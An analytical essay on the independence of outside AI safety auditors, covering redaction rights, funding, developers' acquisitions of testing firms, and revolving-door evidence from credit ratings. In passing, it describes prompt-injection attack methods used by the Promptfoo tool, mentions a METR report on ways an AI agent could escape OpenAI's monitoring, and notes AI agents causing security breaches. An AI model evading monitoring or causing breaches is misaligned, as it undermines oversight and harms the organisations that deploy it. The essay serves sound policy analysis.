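Apollo lowered its terms because the alternative was probably no access at all, but it did not soften its public description of those terms. It had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work, which it calls "meta-transparency", and it used that right early in the pilot, whereas an assessor afraid of losing its client would have waited.

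### Anthropic's arrangements

Anthropic has offered more access but has also put more emphasis on its redaction rights. Boero (2026) reported in October, in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, that six METR evaluators had moved into Anthropic with employee-like access and that the company could not veto their published conclusions. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate, and that it wanted them to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

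The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended heavily on the missing material. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers move faster.

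These terms were better than those METR had accepted earlier in the year. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote a private report for each participating company, and the companies then approved which non-public facts it could use in the public version. A company could therefore keep a fact out by doing nothing, whereas to redact one it would have to object, and METR could tell readers that it had.

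METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low. But METR considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This is some evidence against the claim that METR softens its findings to keep its access. However, "plausible" is cautious wording, and readers who have seen only the public evidence can't tell whether the full evidence would justify something stronger.

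An auditor's independence matters more when its report is heavily redacted. If METR had published all its evidence, another expert could check its reasoning and would have little reason to care about its staff's friendships. Readers who see mainly a conclusion have to trust the people who reached it. Gyges quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some developers' staff. METR deserves credit for disclosing this, but refusing Anthropic's money does not remove the social ties or the shared workspace.

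### The dispute over publication and trade secrets

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had privately sought much more control, citing two unnamed people familiar with the talks.

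Until at least 5 October, OpenAI and Anthropic wanted strict control over what outside evaluators published (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). By 8 October, one of the two people thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. OpenAI told Reuters that it wanted only to remove secret details, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose any large cuts. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods and findings and what they published, but it reserves the right to check and approve a new firm's reports until that firm knows its models better.

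That right is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. It also applies to new firms, which are likely to face the most pressure because they have no record of criticising Anthropic and no reputation that would make dropping them embarrassing. Accenture, which Anthropic pays directly, seems to count as new. If it does, the evaluator with the most money at stake is the one whose reports Anthropic can hold back.

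The developers do have a serious argument about trade secrets. An embedded evaluator may learn how a company trains its models and how much computing power it uses. A rival with this information could save months of work, and evaluators' staff sometimes later work for rivals. Anthropic also makes a safety argument: details that helped other developers move faster would speed up the race it worries about, and some details would help people misuse its models. Both companies may also be preparing to sell shares to the public, so a leak could be very expensive.

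Limits on publication can also give evaluators better access, because a developer that feared publication of its training methods would show them less. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) explains that each side may need information that the other wants to keep private. For example, an evaluator needs details of the model, and the developer may want to see the evaluator's test questions, which lose their value if the developer trains on them.

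OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before publication, which is one of the seven principles for outside assessors covered in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). Computer security researchers accept similar delays because publishing a flaw before it is fixed helps attackers. They usually set a deadline, often 90 days, so that a company cannot suppress a finding by delaying the fix indefinitely.

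Critics reply that the secrets and the safety evidence are often the same information. A person familiar with past dealings with the companies told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. Training methods, for example, are valuable to a rival but may also explain why a model learned to deceive. A developer that can remove anything proprietary can therefore remove much of the evidence for an unfavourable conclusion without breaking its promise not to censor conclusions.

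In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because scientists have no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. A financial auditor can keep the client's records private because other accountants know what the auditor checked and agree on how to check it. AI companies rarely make safety claims precise enough to confirm or refute. Without shared methods, experts need to see the evidence and argue about it, and they cannot develop standards from private judgements.

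METR's November assessment supports her. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it, so more readers would have been useful. But the subject was how to speed up AI research, and publishing all of it might have increased the risk that METR was trying to measure.

The trade-secret argument justifies withholding some details from the public, but not letting the developer alone decide which ones. It is weakest where a redaction affects the conclusion. A second group of experts, independent of the developer, could read the withheld evidence without publishing it. Transluce's agreement comes closest to this, since it sends the full report to a committee, but that committee belongs to OpenAI's foundation.

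Secrecy rules could also make auditors more dependent on the companies they audit. One measure under discussion in October would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That is a sensible precaution for individual staff, but if it applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI, and a commercial firm might get all its fees from one client. Another proposal would have company employees watch the evaluators at work, which might prevent leaks but would also discourage other employees from speaking frankly to the evaluators.

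### Whether refusing payment is enough

Refusing payment from developers removes a financial pressure on auditors. If Anthropic stopped working with METR, METR could still pay its staff, whereas the illustrative firm would lose a fifth of its income in the same situation. The evidence from Gujarat and from bond ratings suggests that this difference would affect what auditors write.

But METR would lose much of its purpose without developers' cooperation. Most of its model evaluations rely on that cooperation, and donors presumably give because METR can see what others can't. An organisation in that position can want to please a developer as much as a paid firm does.

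The record so far is encouraging, because METR has criticised two AI developers without losing its access to either. METR published an unfavourable review of Anthropic's risk report in May 2026, and by October Anthropic had given it employee-like access. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, also published in October, described several ways an AI agent could escape OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI named METR as an embedded assessor the next month and provisionally agreed to another test of the same kind.

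Both decisions came when public attention to AI safety was intense and dropping the best-known evaluator would have looked terrible. A less famous evaluator might not have had that protection. Outsiders rarely hear about evaluators that a developer never invited back, and they cannot see which questions an evaluator chose not to ask.

Refusing payment is therefore not enough to keep an auditor independent while the developer can still withdraw access. The right to disclose refusals and redactions helps because it exposes interference and so discourages it. That right works best during an agreement, and Transluce's and Apollo's pilots will both end within months. If OpenAI disliked either report, it could let the agreement end and choose another auditor without revoking access or redacting anything.

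## Which testing firms AI developers have bought or tried to buy

A developer can also buy the firm that tests it, or a firm whose tools its customers use for testing. By early December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had bought, invested in or hired the staff of at least six firms that test AI systems or make testing tools. None of the six was auditing the developer involved at the time. OpenAI also discussed buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but the purchase did not happen. Goodfire now works inside OpenAI as an embedded assessor.

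### Buyouts, minority stakes and acqui-hires

In a buyout, the buyer acquires the whole firm or a controlling share, and can then decide what the firm sells and to whom. A minority stake does not give control by votes alone, but the investor may still gain influence through a board seat, regular financial information or a say over a later sale. An acqui-hire is a deal made mainly to hire a firm's staff. The firm's service usually ends because few people remain to run it.

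The table covers deals by companies that train leading models. Two of the firms count as testing firms only loosely, since testing was a small part of Scale AI's business and Neptune made software for tracking training runs, not for testing safety.

| Date | Buyer and target | Type | What the target did, and for whom | Price | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI, Context.ai | Acqui-hire | Software for judging how well AI products answered their users; for businesses | Undisclosed | Context.ai wound down its products |
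| April 2025 | Anthropic, Goodfire | Minority stake | Tools for reading and changing a model's inner workings; for businesses and researchers | Undisclosed part of a $50 million round | Goodfire stayed separate |
| June 2025 | Meta, Scale AI | Minority stake of 49%, without votes | Training data and model tests; for developers and governments | $14.3 billion | Scale's chief executive joined Meta; Google and OpenAI moved work elsewhere |
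| August 2025 | Anthropic, Humanloop | Acqui-hire | Software for testing and monitoring AI products; for businesses | Undisclosed | Humanloop closed its service in September 2025 |
| December 2025 | OpenAI, Neptune | Buyout | Software for tracking training runs; for developers, including OpenAI | Reportedly under $400 million, in shares | Neptune closed its service to outside customers in early 2026 |
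| March 2026 | OpenAI, Promptfoo | Buyout | Software for attacking and testing AI products; for businesses and individual programmers | Undisclosed | The free tool continues |
| Mid to late 2026 | OpenAI, Goodfire | Attempted buyout | As above | Over $5 billion under discussion | No sale; Goodfire became an embedded assessor at OpenAI |

Companies often do not announce small acqui-hires, so the table probably misses some.

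### Promptfoo

Ian Webster began Promptfoo as a spare-time project while he led a team building AI products at Discord, a chat service with 200 million users. According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, he had found that ordinary security scanners could not handle the ways language models fail. They could not detect a prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that the model will read, or a model promising a customer something it had no authority to give. Webster and Michael D'Angelo turned the project into a company in 2024.

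Promptfoo's software attacks a finished product as a hostile user would. For example, if a bank has built an assistant on a developer's model, Promptfoo opens a conversation with the assistant and uses a second model to write the attacks. If the assistant refuses a direct request for another customer's balance, the second model might put the request inside a document and ask for a summary. When an attack works, the software records it, analyses why it worked and tries variations to find deeper faults. It also looks for failures that involve no hacking, such as a homework tutor that gives political opinions.

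The bank chooses the tests and reads the results, so Promptfoo was a toolmaker. Its popularity is easy to overstate because the published figures measure different things. In July 2025, Promptfoo said more than 30 of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were running its paid platform. In March 2026, Webster and D'Angelo wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500, or over 125 companies, used it, but that figure seems to include teams using the free version. They also said 350,000 developers had tried the tool and 130,000 used it each month. Promptfoo's website listed teams at Anthropic and Google among its users.

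OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March that it had agreed to buy the company. It planned to build the technology into Frontier, a platform it had launched a month earlier for businesses to build and run AI agents. Frontier's agents can work in a company's customer records, data stores and internal ticketing systems, so a successful attack on one could do much more damage than a chatbot's offensive reply. Businesses therefore have good reason to want agents tested before they deploy them, which gave OpenAI a reason to include testing in Frontier. OpenAI also promised reports that would help customers document their testing and meet compliance requirements.

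OpenAI and Promptfoo did not disclose the price of their deal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buying AI Security Startup Promptfoo to Safeguard Agents* (2026). Promptfoo had 23 employees and had raised about $23 million. PitchBook's estimates of its value before the deal differ between two articles. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* gives $86 million after the July 2025 investment round, while CRN's *OpenAI Bets On AI Agent Security With Promptfoo Acquisition* gives about $119 million. Neither figure is the purchase price, which could have been much higher.

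OpenAI promised to keep developing the open-source version, which anyone can read and use for free. Webster and D'Angelo added that the tool would keep supporting a range of models and providers. The second promise matters more to a business choosing between developers, because the business needs to run the same attacks on OpenAI's model and on Anthropic's to see which holds up better.

Promptfoo's MIT licence gives the first promise some force because it lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code. OpenAI cannot take back the versions already published. Outside programmers could continue from them if OpenAI stopped developing the tool, though the people who know the code best now work for OpenAI. The licence does not oblige OpenAI to write new attacks, keep up with rivals' models or put its best features in the free version.

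So far OpenAI appears to have kept both promises. In a notice dated 16 March, Promptfoo said it had joined OpenAI and kept its licence. On 3 June OpenAI (2026) said it was winding down Evals, its own testing product, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement. Evals kept tests and results on OpenAI's platform, whereas Promptfoo keeps the tests in a file that users can run on their own computers and lets them select a different provider. OpenAI was therefore moving its customers to a tool that makes it easier to try rivals. Cankurt's product review *Promptfoo*, updated on 6 November 2026, still lists a free MIT-licensed core and support for Anthropic's and Google's models.

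Eight months is a short time, and OpenAI has had little reason to break these promises while it is trying to win users over. A better test would be whether Promptfoo still supports a rival's new model promptly when that model is taking customers from OpenAI.

### Goodfire

On 16 November 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken several times with Goodfire while OpenAI's staff tried to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer. OpenAI could tell from its records what the agents had done, but not why. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer, which might help explain the agents' behaviour.

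The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* says Altman paid special attention to the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who used to work at OpenAI. Buying Goodfire would have brought him back, which makes the proposed deal look partly like an acqui-hire. At this price, though, OpenAI would surely have wanted the technology too.

The price under discussion was at least four times Goodfire's $1.25 billion valuation in February, when investors put in $150 million. That would have bought them about 12% of the company if the valuation included the new money. At a price of $5 billion, their stake would have been worth $600 million, a gain of $450 million in less than a year. The proposed price was also about 70 times what METR's donors had committed by August. A developer may be willing to pay far more to own a team of specialists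 than donors will give to keep one independent.

Little is publicly known about why Goodfire did not sell to OpenAI. Mowshowitz says Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable in some other way, and he leaves readers to draw their own conclusions about its motives. "More valuable" could mean that the founders expected the company to be worth over $5 billion by itself, or that they thought they would do more good by working with several developers. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors could properly have considered the second reason, but nothing public shows which one mattered more. It is also unclear whether OpenAI ever made a formal offer.

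The talks covered a possible partnership as well as a purchase, and OpenAI got a partnership. The day The Information published its report, OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its four embedded assessors. Altman told a conference the same day that outside opinions on safety work would become increasingly important, according to NPR. Goodfire's work on OpenAI's training runs is close to what it might have done if OpenAI had bought it.

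Anthropic already owned part of Goodfire. It joined the $50 million round that Menlo Ventures led in April 2025. Goodfire named Anthropic as an investor but did not disclose the amount. Anthropic is not on the list of investors in the February 2026 round, but the list ends with "and others", so it could have invested again. The Information still called Goodfire "Anthropic-backed" in November.

OpenAI is a client of Goodfire and also tried to buy it, which affects Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. If the purchase had gone through, Anthropic would probably have profited by selling its Goodfire shares to OpenAI. Because it did not, a firm that Anthropic has invested in is now examining OpenAI's training runs. A small shareholder has no automatic right to see a client's secrets, and Goodfire presumably owes OpenAI confidentiality. But OpenAI has reason to ask what information Goodfire gives its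 investors. Readers of Goodfire's published findings also have reason to ask whether the purchase talks might resume.

### Scale AI and the clients that left

In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, in non-voting shares. Scale hired large numbers of contractors to label data and to write and grade answers, which developers used to train their models. Alexandr Wang, Scale's founder and chief executive, left to lead Meta's new AI laboratory and took some colleagues with him, but kept his seat on Scale's board. The Information treated the investment as an example of big technology companies acquiring AI start-ups, and that seems a fair description of the result, even though Meta did not buy a majority of the company.

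Scale's other clients had reason to worry. A developer that orders thousands of worked examples in chemistry, say, reveals that it is trying to improve its model's chemistry, and it may also give the contractors early models to grade. Scale said it remained independent and that Meta would not see other customers' confidential information. Reuters reported within days that Google, Scale's largest customer, still planned to take its work elsewhere. Google had expected to spend about $200 million with Scale that year. OpenAI also confirmed it was ending its work with Scale.

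Meta's investment very likely played a part in this, given the timing of Google's decision, but there were other causes. OpenAI said that it had begun reducing its work with Scale months before the investment and that Scale had supplied only a small part of its data. Scale cut about 200 people, 14% of its staff, in July, and its new chief executive said the company had expanded its generative AI business too quickly.

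An audit firm might lose clients even faster after such a deal, because Scale's clients worried about revealing their plans, while an auditor may also learn about their weaknesses. The illustrative firm with five developers as clients would lose 80% of its income if one of them bought a large stake and the other four left. A smaller stake need not drive other developers away. After Anthropic invested in Goodfire, OpenAI still hired the firm and considered a much larger deal.

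### Products that closed

Humanloop, a London start-up, made software that let companies compare prompts, test their AI products and monitor them in use. Its customers included the language-learning company Duolingo and the payroll software company Gusto. In August 2025 Anthropic hired Humanloop's three founders and most of its team, but said it had not bought the company's assets or intellectual property. Humanloop closed its platform on 8 September. Customers had to export their work and find another tool within weeks, although Anthropic had no apparent objection to the product.

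OpenAI had made a similar deal in April 2025 for the team behind Context.ai, which sold software for analysing how people used AI products and how well the products responded. That service also ended. Such deals are cheap for the buyer and attract little attention, but each removes a supplier that worked with several developers' models.

A full buyout may have the same result. OpenAI was already using Neptune's software to track the thousands of measurements a training run produces when it agreed to buy the company in December 2025. Neptune then stopped serving outside customers. Promptfoo's tool survived under the same owner, perhaps because OpenAI's business customers needed it, whereas Neptune's other customers included organisations training their own models, which OpenAI had less to gain from helping.

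These cases suggest that a testing service is more likely to stay available after an acquisition if the new owner can sell it to its own customers, or if outsiders already have the code. An audit has neither protection, because much of its value lies in the judgement of the people who do it. If a developer hired those people, former clients would have no program to keep using.

### Buyers that do not train leading models

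Security and networking companies have bought more of the established AI testing firms than AI developers have. Cisco announced its purchase of Robust Intelligence in August 2024. Palo Alto Networks announced a deal for Protect AI in April 2025, and Check Point announced one for Lakera that September. None of the buyers announced a price at the time, but press reports put Protect AI at more than $500 million and Lakera at about $300 million.

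All three targets sold security products to businesses using AI. Robust Intelligence ran automated attacks on models to find their weaknesses and made filters to block the attacks. Protect AI checked model files for malicious code, among other things. Lakera was known for Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. The players' attempts helped Lakera learn how people attack models. The buyers added these abilities to security products they already sold to large companies.

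Cisco does not compete with OpenAI or Google to sell leading models, so it has less reason to hide their faults. In January 2025, a few months after Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, the former Robust Intelligence team and researchers at the University of Pennsylvania tested DeepSeek's R1 model with 50 harmful requests. They reported that the model failed to block any of them, and published less severe but still unflattering results for models from Meta and OpenAI. A team inside OpenAI might have been slower to publish the OpenAI result.

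Security companies have other interests, however. They sell protection, so alarming test results help their sales, the same conflict that a firm selling repairs has. They may also invest in developers. Cisco's investment arm took part in Anthropic's funding round in March 2025, two months after the DeepSeek results. A testing team is safer with a buyer that doesn't train models than with one that does, but the buyer's ownership still needs to be disclosed.

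### Whether a developer has bought its own auditor

As of early December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have bought, or tried to buy, an organisation whose main work is publishing judgements on that developer's safety. Of the six firms that developers bought, invested in or hired from, five were toolmakers (Context.ai, Goodfire, Humanloop, Neptune and Promptfoo) and the sixth, Scale, was mainly a contractor. None was an auditor of the developer that made the deal.

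Scale came closest to being an auditor. Its research team published rankings of leading models, and in February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose the company to help test models. The rankings included models from Meta, which bought 49% of Scale. Promptfoo had also published results from automated attacks on well-known models, including OpenAI's. Both firms were therefore evaluators at times, but neither was an auditor, and neither made most of its money from publishing scores.

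The lack of known cases is weak evidence that developers are avoiding such purchases. OpenAI and Goodfire talked for months before the public heard about it, and talks about a smaller deal with a lesser-known firm might never become public. Developers have also had few auditors to buy. METR, Transluce and AVERI are nonprofits, so a developer could hire their staff but not buy the organizations.

Apollo has been easier to buy since it became a company in January 2026, and other nonprofits could make the same change. Apollo has announced no plan to sell, and no developer is known to have made it an offer.

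## What a buyout does to an auditor's independence

There are four arguments against letting an AI developer buy an auditor: the firm can no longer audit its new owner, rival developers will stop giving it access, the already small number of qualified auditors will fall, and auditors hoping to be bought will soften their reports long before anyone makes an offer. A deal can cause some of these harms without the others. The last is the most worrying because it could affect firms that nobody ever buys.

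### Auditing the owner

By definition, a firm owned by a developer cannot be that developer's independent auditor. The developer can replace the firm's managers, cut its budget and decide what it publishes, so the firm is in much the same position as the internal audit departments that Brundage and colleagues rule out.

Defenders of buyouts can reply that the buyer's own testing may improve. Suppose an outside team spends a month arranging access and finds a serious flaw two weeks before a release. Working inside the company, the same people might have found it during training, when it was easier to fix, and they could have asked any engineer about it without prior approval. That could make the model safer. OpenAI approached Goodfire while trying to explain security breaches by its own AI, so better testing was probably a large part of its motive.

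But a bank or an insurer wants to know whether the flaw existed and whether the developer fixed it. If the only people who know work for the developer, the bank or insurer has to take the developer's word, however good the testing was.

### Access to rival developers

Whether rivals stop cooperating after a buyout depends on what the firm needs to see. Promptfoo needs to see very little because its customers run the software themselves. When a bank uses Promptfoo to attack an assistant built on Claude, Anthropic doesn't have to trust OpenAI with any secrets. According to Sacra's *Promptfoo Trust Risk Post Acquisition*, the main risk is to customers' trust. A business that uses several developers' models may prefer a testing tool whose owner sells none of them.

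An embedded assessor needs far more, including unreleased models and training records. Google seems very unlikely to let an OpenAI subsidiary examine its largest training run. Its decision to take its work away from Scale AI after Meta's investment is some evidence for this, although Scale had other problems at the time.

Rival developers sometimes consider testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes one such plan, which predated OpenAI's security incidents of 2026. In a deal like that, each company shows the other its weaknesses and can retaliate if the other misuses what it learns. A developer whose auditor a rival has just bought lacks that protection. It would reveal its weaknesses in exchange for an audit it could buy from someone else.

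An auditor may lose access to developers' models even before it is sold. A serious buyer inspects a firm's contracts and accounts before paying. The auditor could withhold its clients' technical secrets, but the contracts alone might reveal that one of the buyer's rivals had ordered three extra months of testing on an unreleased model. A developer that heard about the sale talks could reasonably suspend the auditor's access until they ended.

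The claim is therefore strong for embedded audits after a full purchase but weak for software that customers run themselves, especially if the code is open source.

### The number of qualified auditors

Few qualified auditors exist. If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, OpenAI would have had three outside assessors in November 2026 instead of four. Other developers might also have stopped using Goodfire, and the whole field would then have lost an assessor. Brundage and colleagues list the need to rapidly increase the number of audit providers among the field's most urgent challenges.

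Developers are also looking at firms in neighbouring fields. In October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Eyes Acquisition That Could Boost Cybersecurity Business* reported that OpenAI was in early talks to buy Trail of Bits, a security firm that finds and fixes vulnerabilities in open-source software. No purchase is confirmed. A full audit has to check whether a thief could copy a developer's models, so an auditor would want to hire or subcontract people with these skills.

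The claim that buyouts reduce the number of independent auditors has the strongest counterarguments. One is that a large sale attracts founders and investors. If a $5 billion purchase persuaded investors to put another $100 million into new testing firms, that would pay for about 215 person-years at AVERI's planned cost per person, which on paper could more than replace the acquired firm. Developers' trust takes longer to replace. METR, for example, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 and got employee-like access at Anthropic about three and a half years later.

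Staff can also leave the buyer and start a new auditing firm. To discourage this, buyers often pay in shares that employees forfeit if they leave early. California law generally lets employees join or start a competitor, but it allows a buyer to restrict people who sell their own shares in a business from competing with it. The founders, who have the best chance of raising money for a new firm, may have to wait several years. Less senior staff could move sooner, and open-source tools would save them from rebuilding everything.

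The number of auditors might recover within a few years. But investors who entered the field because of a $5 billion sale would probably hope for a similar sale, which could affect every report their firms wrote in the meantime.

### How the hope of a sale could soften reports

Suppose the owners of an audit firm think there is a 20% chance that a developer will buy it for $5 billion, roughly the price OpenAI discussed for Goodfire. They expect that publishing a harsh report on that developer would reduce the chance to 19%. Publishing would then cost them 1% of $5 billion, or $50 million, in expectation. That is far more than the audit fee of about $1.3 million, so the owners would still have a strong financial reason to soften the report even if the developer paid the fee in full and promised to hire the firm again.

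That figure is somewhat too high because the owners would still have a firm if nobody bought it. If that firm were worth $1.25 billion, the value investors gave Goodfire in February 2026, the sale would bring in an extra $3.75 billion. Each percentage point would then be worth $37.5 million, still almost 30 times the fee. A founder with 20% of the shares would lose $7.5 million in expectation, and a researcher with 0.1% would lose $37,500.

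The effect depends heavily on the sale price. If the firm could expect only $100 million from a sale and was worth $25 million without one, a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a sale would be worth $750,000, less than the fee for one audit. Its owners should worry more about losing the client.

The prospect of a sale also gives owners a reason to stay honest. If someone exposed the softened report before the sale, the buyer might walk away, and the owners would lose the whole 20% chance. In this example, softening increases the owners' expected proceeds only if the risk of exposure is below 5%, because a 5% chance of losing everything cancels the extra percentage point. The sale price doesn't affect this threshold, since a higher price raises the gain and the loss in the same proportion. But the risk of exposure deters the owners only until the sale, because afterwards they have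 their money and the new owner has little reason to reopen old reports.

The prospect of a sale can influence founders even if they never do these sums. A founder who has met a developer's chief executive several times to discuss a sale might come to think a harsh sentence in an audit report is unfair. Outsiders can see a fee in a contract and a shareholding in a company's records, but they can't see that a founder hopes to sell, and they might not learn of actual talks either. If the talks covered a partnership as well as a purchase, as OpenAI's with Goodfire did, an auditor could be negotiating its access and its sale price with the same executives.

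No public evidence shows that an auditor has softened a report on an AI developer in the hope of being bought. Apollo, which a developer could now buy, has publicly criticised the limits on its access to OpenAI. That is a good sign, although complaining about access is easier than telling a possible buyer that its model is dangerous.

### Why venture-backed firms feel this most

A venture capital fund usually has to return money to its investors within about ten years. It earns little from an audit firm's yearly profits, so it needs to sell its shares, either through a sale of the company or on the stock market. Founders know this when they accept the investment, and the fund may have a seat on the board that decides whether to sell. Partners in a traditional accounting firm have less to gain from a sale, because they live on the firm's yearly profits and usually give up their shares when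 they retire.

An auditor that listed on the stock market would avoid selling to a developer but would still face pressure from shareholders. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, compared the ratings of Moody's and S&P before and after Moody's became a listed company in 2000. Moody's ratings became significantly more favourable to bond issuers relative to S&P's, especially for clients where the conflict of interest was greater. The researchers found little evidence that the higher ratings were better at predicting default.

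Moody's was already charging issuers before it listed, so fees alone can't explain the change. It probably happened because managers who answered to stock market investors, and perhaps held shares themselves, cared more about growth. The comparison with S&P suggests that a change of ownership can alter a firm's judgements even when its clients stay the same. It doesn't show how a rating agency without shareholders would have behaved, because S&P belonged to a listed publishing company throughout.

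### Job offers to nonprofit staff

Nobody can get rich by selling a nonprofit, but its staff can still hope for jobs at a developer. Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 a year at a nonprofit and could earn $1 million at a developer, a difference of $2.8 million over four years. If a harsh report reduced the chance of an offer by ten percentage points, it would cost the evaluator an expected $280,000, nearly a year's pay at the nonprofit.

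The prospect of a job at an AI developer puts less pressure on a nonprofit auditor's staff, in one respect, than the prospect of a sale puts on a firm's owners. The nonprofit gains nothing when an employee leaves, so its managers have good reason to object if someone goes easy on a future employer. In a venture-backed firm, the managers, investors and researchers may all profit from a sale, which would leave nobody inside with a financial reason to object.

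The closest evidence comes from credit analysts who went to work for companies they had rated. *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia, 2016) compared these analysts' ratings of their future employers with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Suppose two agencies both rate a company BBB. If both later raise the rating, the company's finances have probably improved. If only one does, and its analyst then joins the company, the analyst may have been too generous. By measuring how the gap between agencies' ratings changed before analysts left, the researchers could separate leniency from real improvement.

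"Revolving Doors on Wall Street" found that credit rating analysts inflated the ratings of their future employers before they changed jobs. It found no evidence that the same analysts inflated the ratings of other companies, so general leniency does not explain the result. Market measures of the future employers' credit quality also showed that the inflated ratings had become less informative, which makes it less likely that the analysts had simply noticed these companies improving before anyone else did.

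The study covered only analysts who got jobs, so it cannot show how many others softened a rating in the hope of an offer they never got. It also cannot show whether the leniency began with a vague hope or a signed contract. If it began with a contract, an auditing firm could avoid much of the problem by removing staff from an audit once they start negotiating for a job, but this would be too late if the leniency began earlier.

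Stock analysts seem to behave similarly. *The Revolving Door of Sell-Side Analysts* (Lourie, 2019) examined analysts' final year before they joined a company they covered. Their profit forecasts, target prices and recommendations were biased in ways that suggested they were trying to please their future employer.

### Whether harshness pays

The main counterargument is that a reputation for harshness may make a firm more valuable. A developer that wants to find its own faults should prefer to buy the firm that is best at finding them.

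Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, supports this reply. She followed 245 analysts at Moody's who produced 24,406 ratings of securitised debt, such as bonds backed by home loans, between 2000 and 2009. She measured each analyst's accuracy by how far Moody's later corrected the ratings. A separate team made those corrections, so the original analysts could not easily hide their mistakes. Of the analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that arranged deals Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had personally rated.

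Prestigious banks were 78% more likely to hire an analyst who was one standard deviation more accurate than average. That might only mean that good analysts had more choice of jobs, so Kempf also checked how the same analysts' accuracy changed when banks were hiring more. She estimates that a one standard deviation rise in the chance of a bank job improved accuracy by 38% to 44%. Banning moves to banks could therefore make ratings worse, because analysts would have less reason to show how good they were.

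Government lawyers may respond in the same way. Treasury & Risk (2012) reported a study finding that the prospect of a private-sector job made lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission enforce the rules more vigorously. But many of these lawyers move to law firms that defend a wide range of companies, where a record of tough enforcement helps them get hired, while AI evaluators are more likely to move to a company they have tested.

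However, Kempf also found that a bank was more likely to hire an analyst who had been optimistic about its own deals, although optimism in general did not improve an analyst's chances of getting a job at a bank. An ambitious analyst could therefore build a reputation for rigour by being accurate about almost everyone, while going easy on the one bank they hoped to join. Such favouritism fits what Cornaggia and colleagues found, and it would be hard to spot in a firm's overall record.

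According to ProMarket, Kempf argues that analysts rarely rate their future employer before moving. That is less reassuring in AI, which has so few employers. METR says it has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon on trial risk assessments, so a METR employee who leaves for a leading developer will probably join one that METR has assessed. The same problem arises when a developer buys an auditing firm. Only a handful of developers could pay $5 billion for one, and most of them would already be its clients or clients it hoped to win.

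Harsh audits should therefore benefit an auditor when they demonstrate its skill to many possible buyers, but much less when they embarrass the most likely one. An auditor might even profit from telling a developer everything in private and publishing a milder report. This would show the developer how good the auditor was but leave the public less informed than it should be. Customers and insurers who rely on the published report would be harmed most.

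### Three possible deals

A hypothetical firm worth $1.25 billion audits both OpenAI and Anthropic. The table compares three deals it might make and their likely effects.

| Deal | Audits of OpenAI | Access to other developers | Number of auditors | Likely slant in reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI buys the whole firm | End | Embedded work probably ends | Falls by one | Gentle on OpenAI before the sale |
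| Anthropic buys 10% | Continue, with a conflict of interest | Probably continues, with more limits | Unchanged | Gentle on Anthropic; possibly harsh on OpenAI |
| A security company that trains no leading models buys the whole firm | Continue | Continues | Unchanged at first | Towards alarm |

OpenAI's purchase would also make the firm's earlier reports less credible. If the firm published a favourable report on OpenAI in March and OpenAI bought the firm in September, readers would wonder whether the talks had begun before the report came out. The report might be accurate, but the firm could be unable to convince anyone of that. This deal would do the most harm to outside auditing, even if it made OpenAI's models safer.

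If Anthropic were a minority shareholder in the auditing firm, a favourable report on its rival OpenAI or an unfavourable report on Anthropic would be fairly convincing, because either would go against Anthropic's interests. Criticism of OpenAI or praise for Anthropic would need more evidence.

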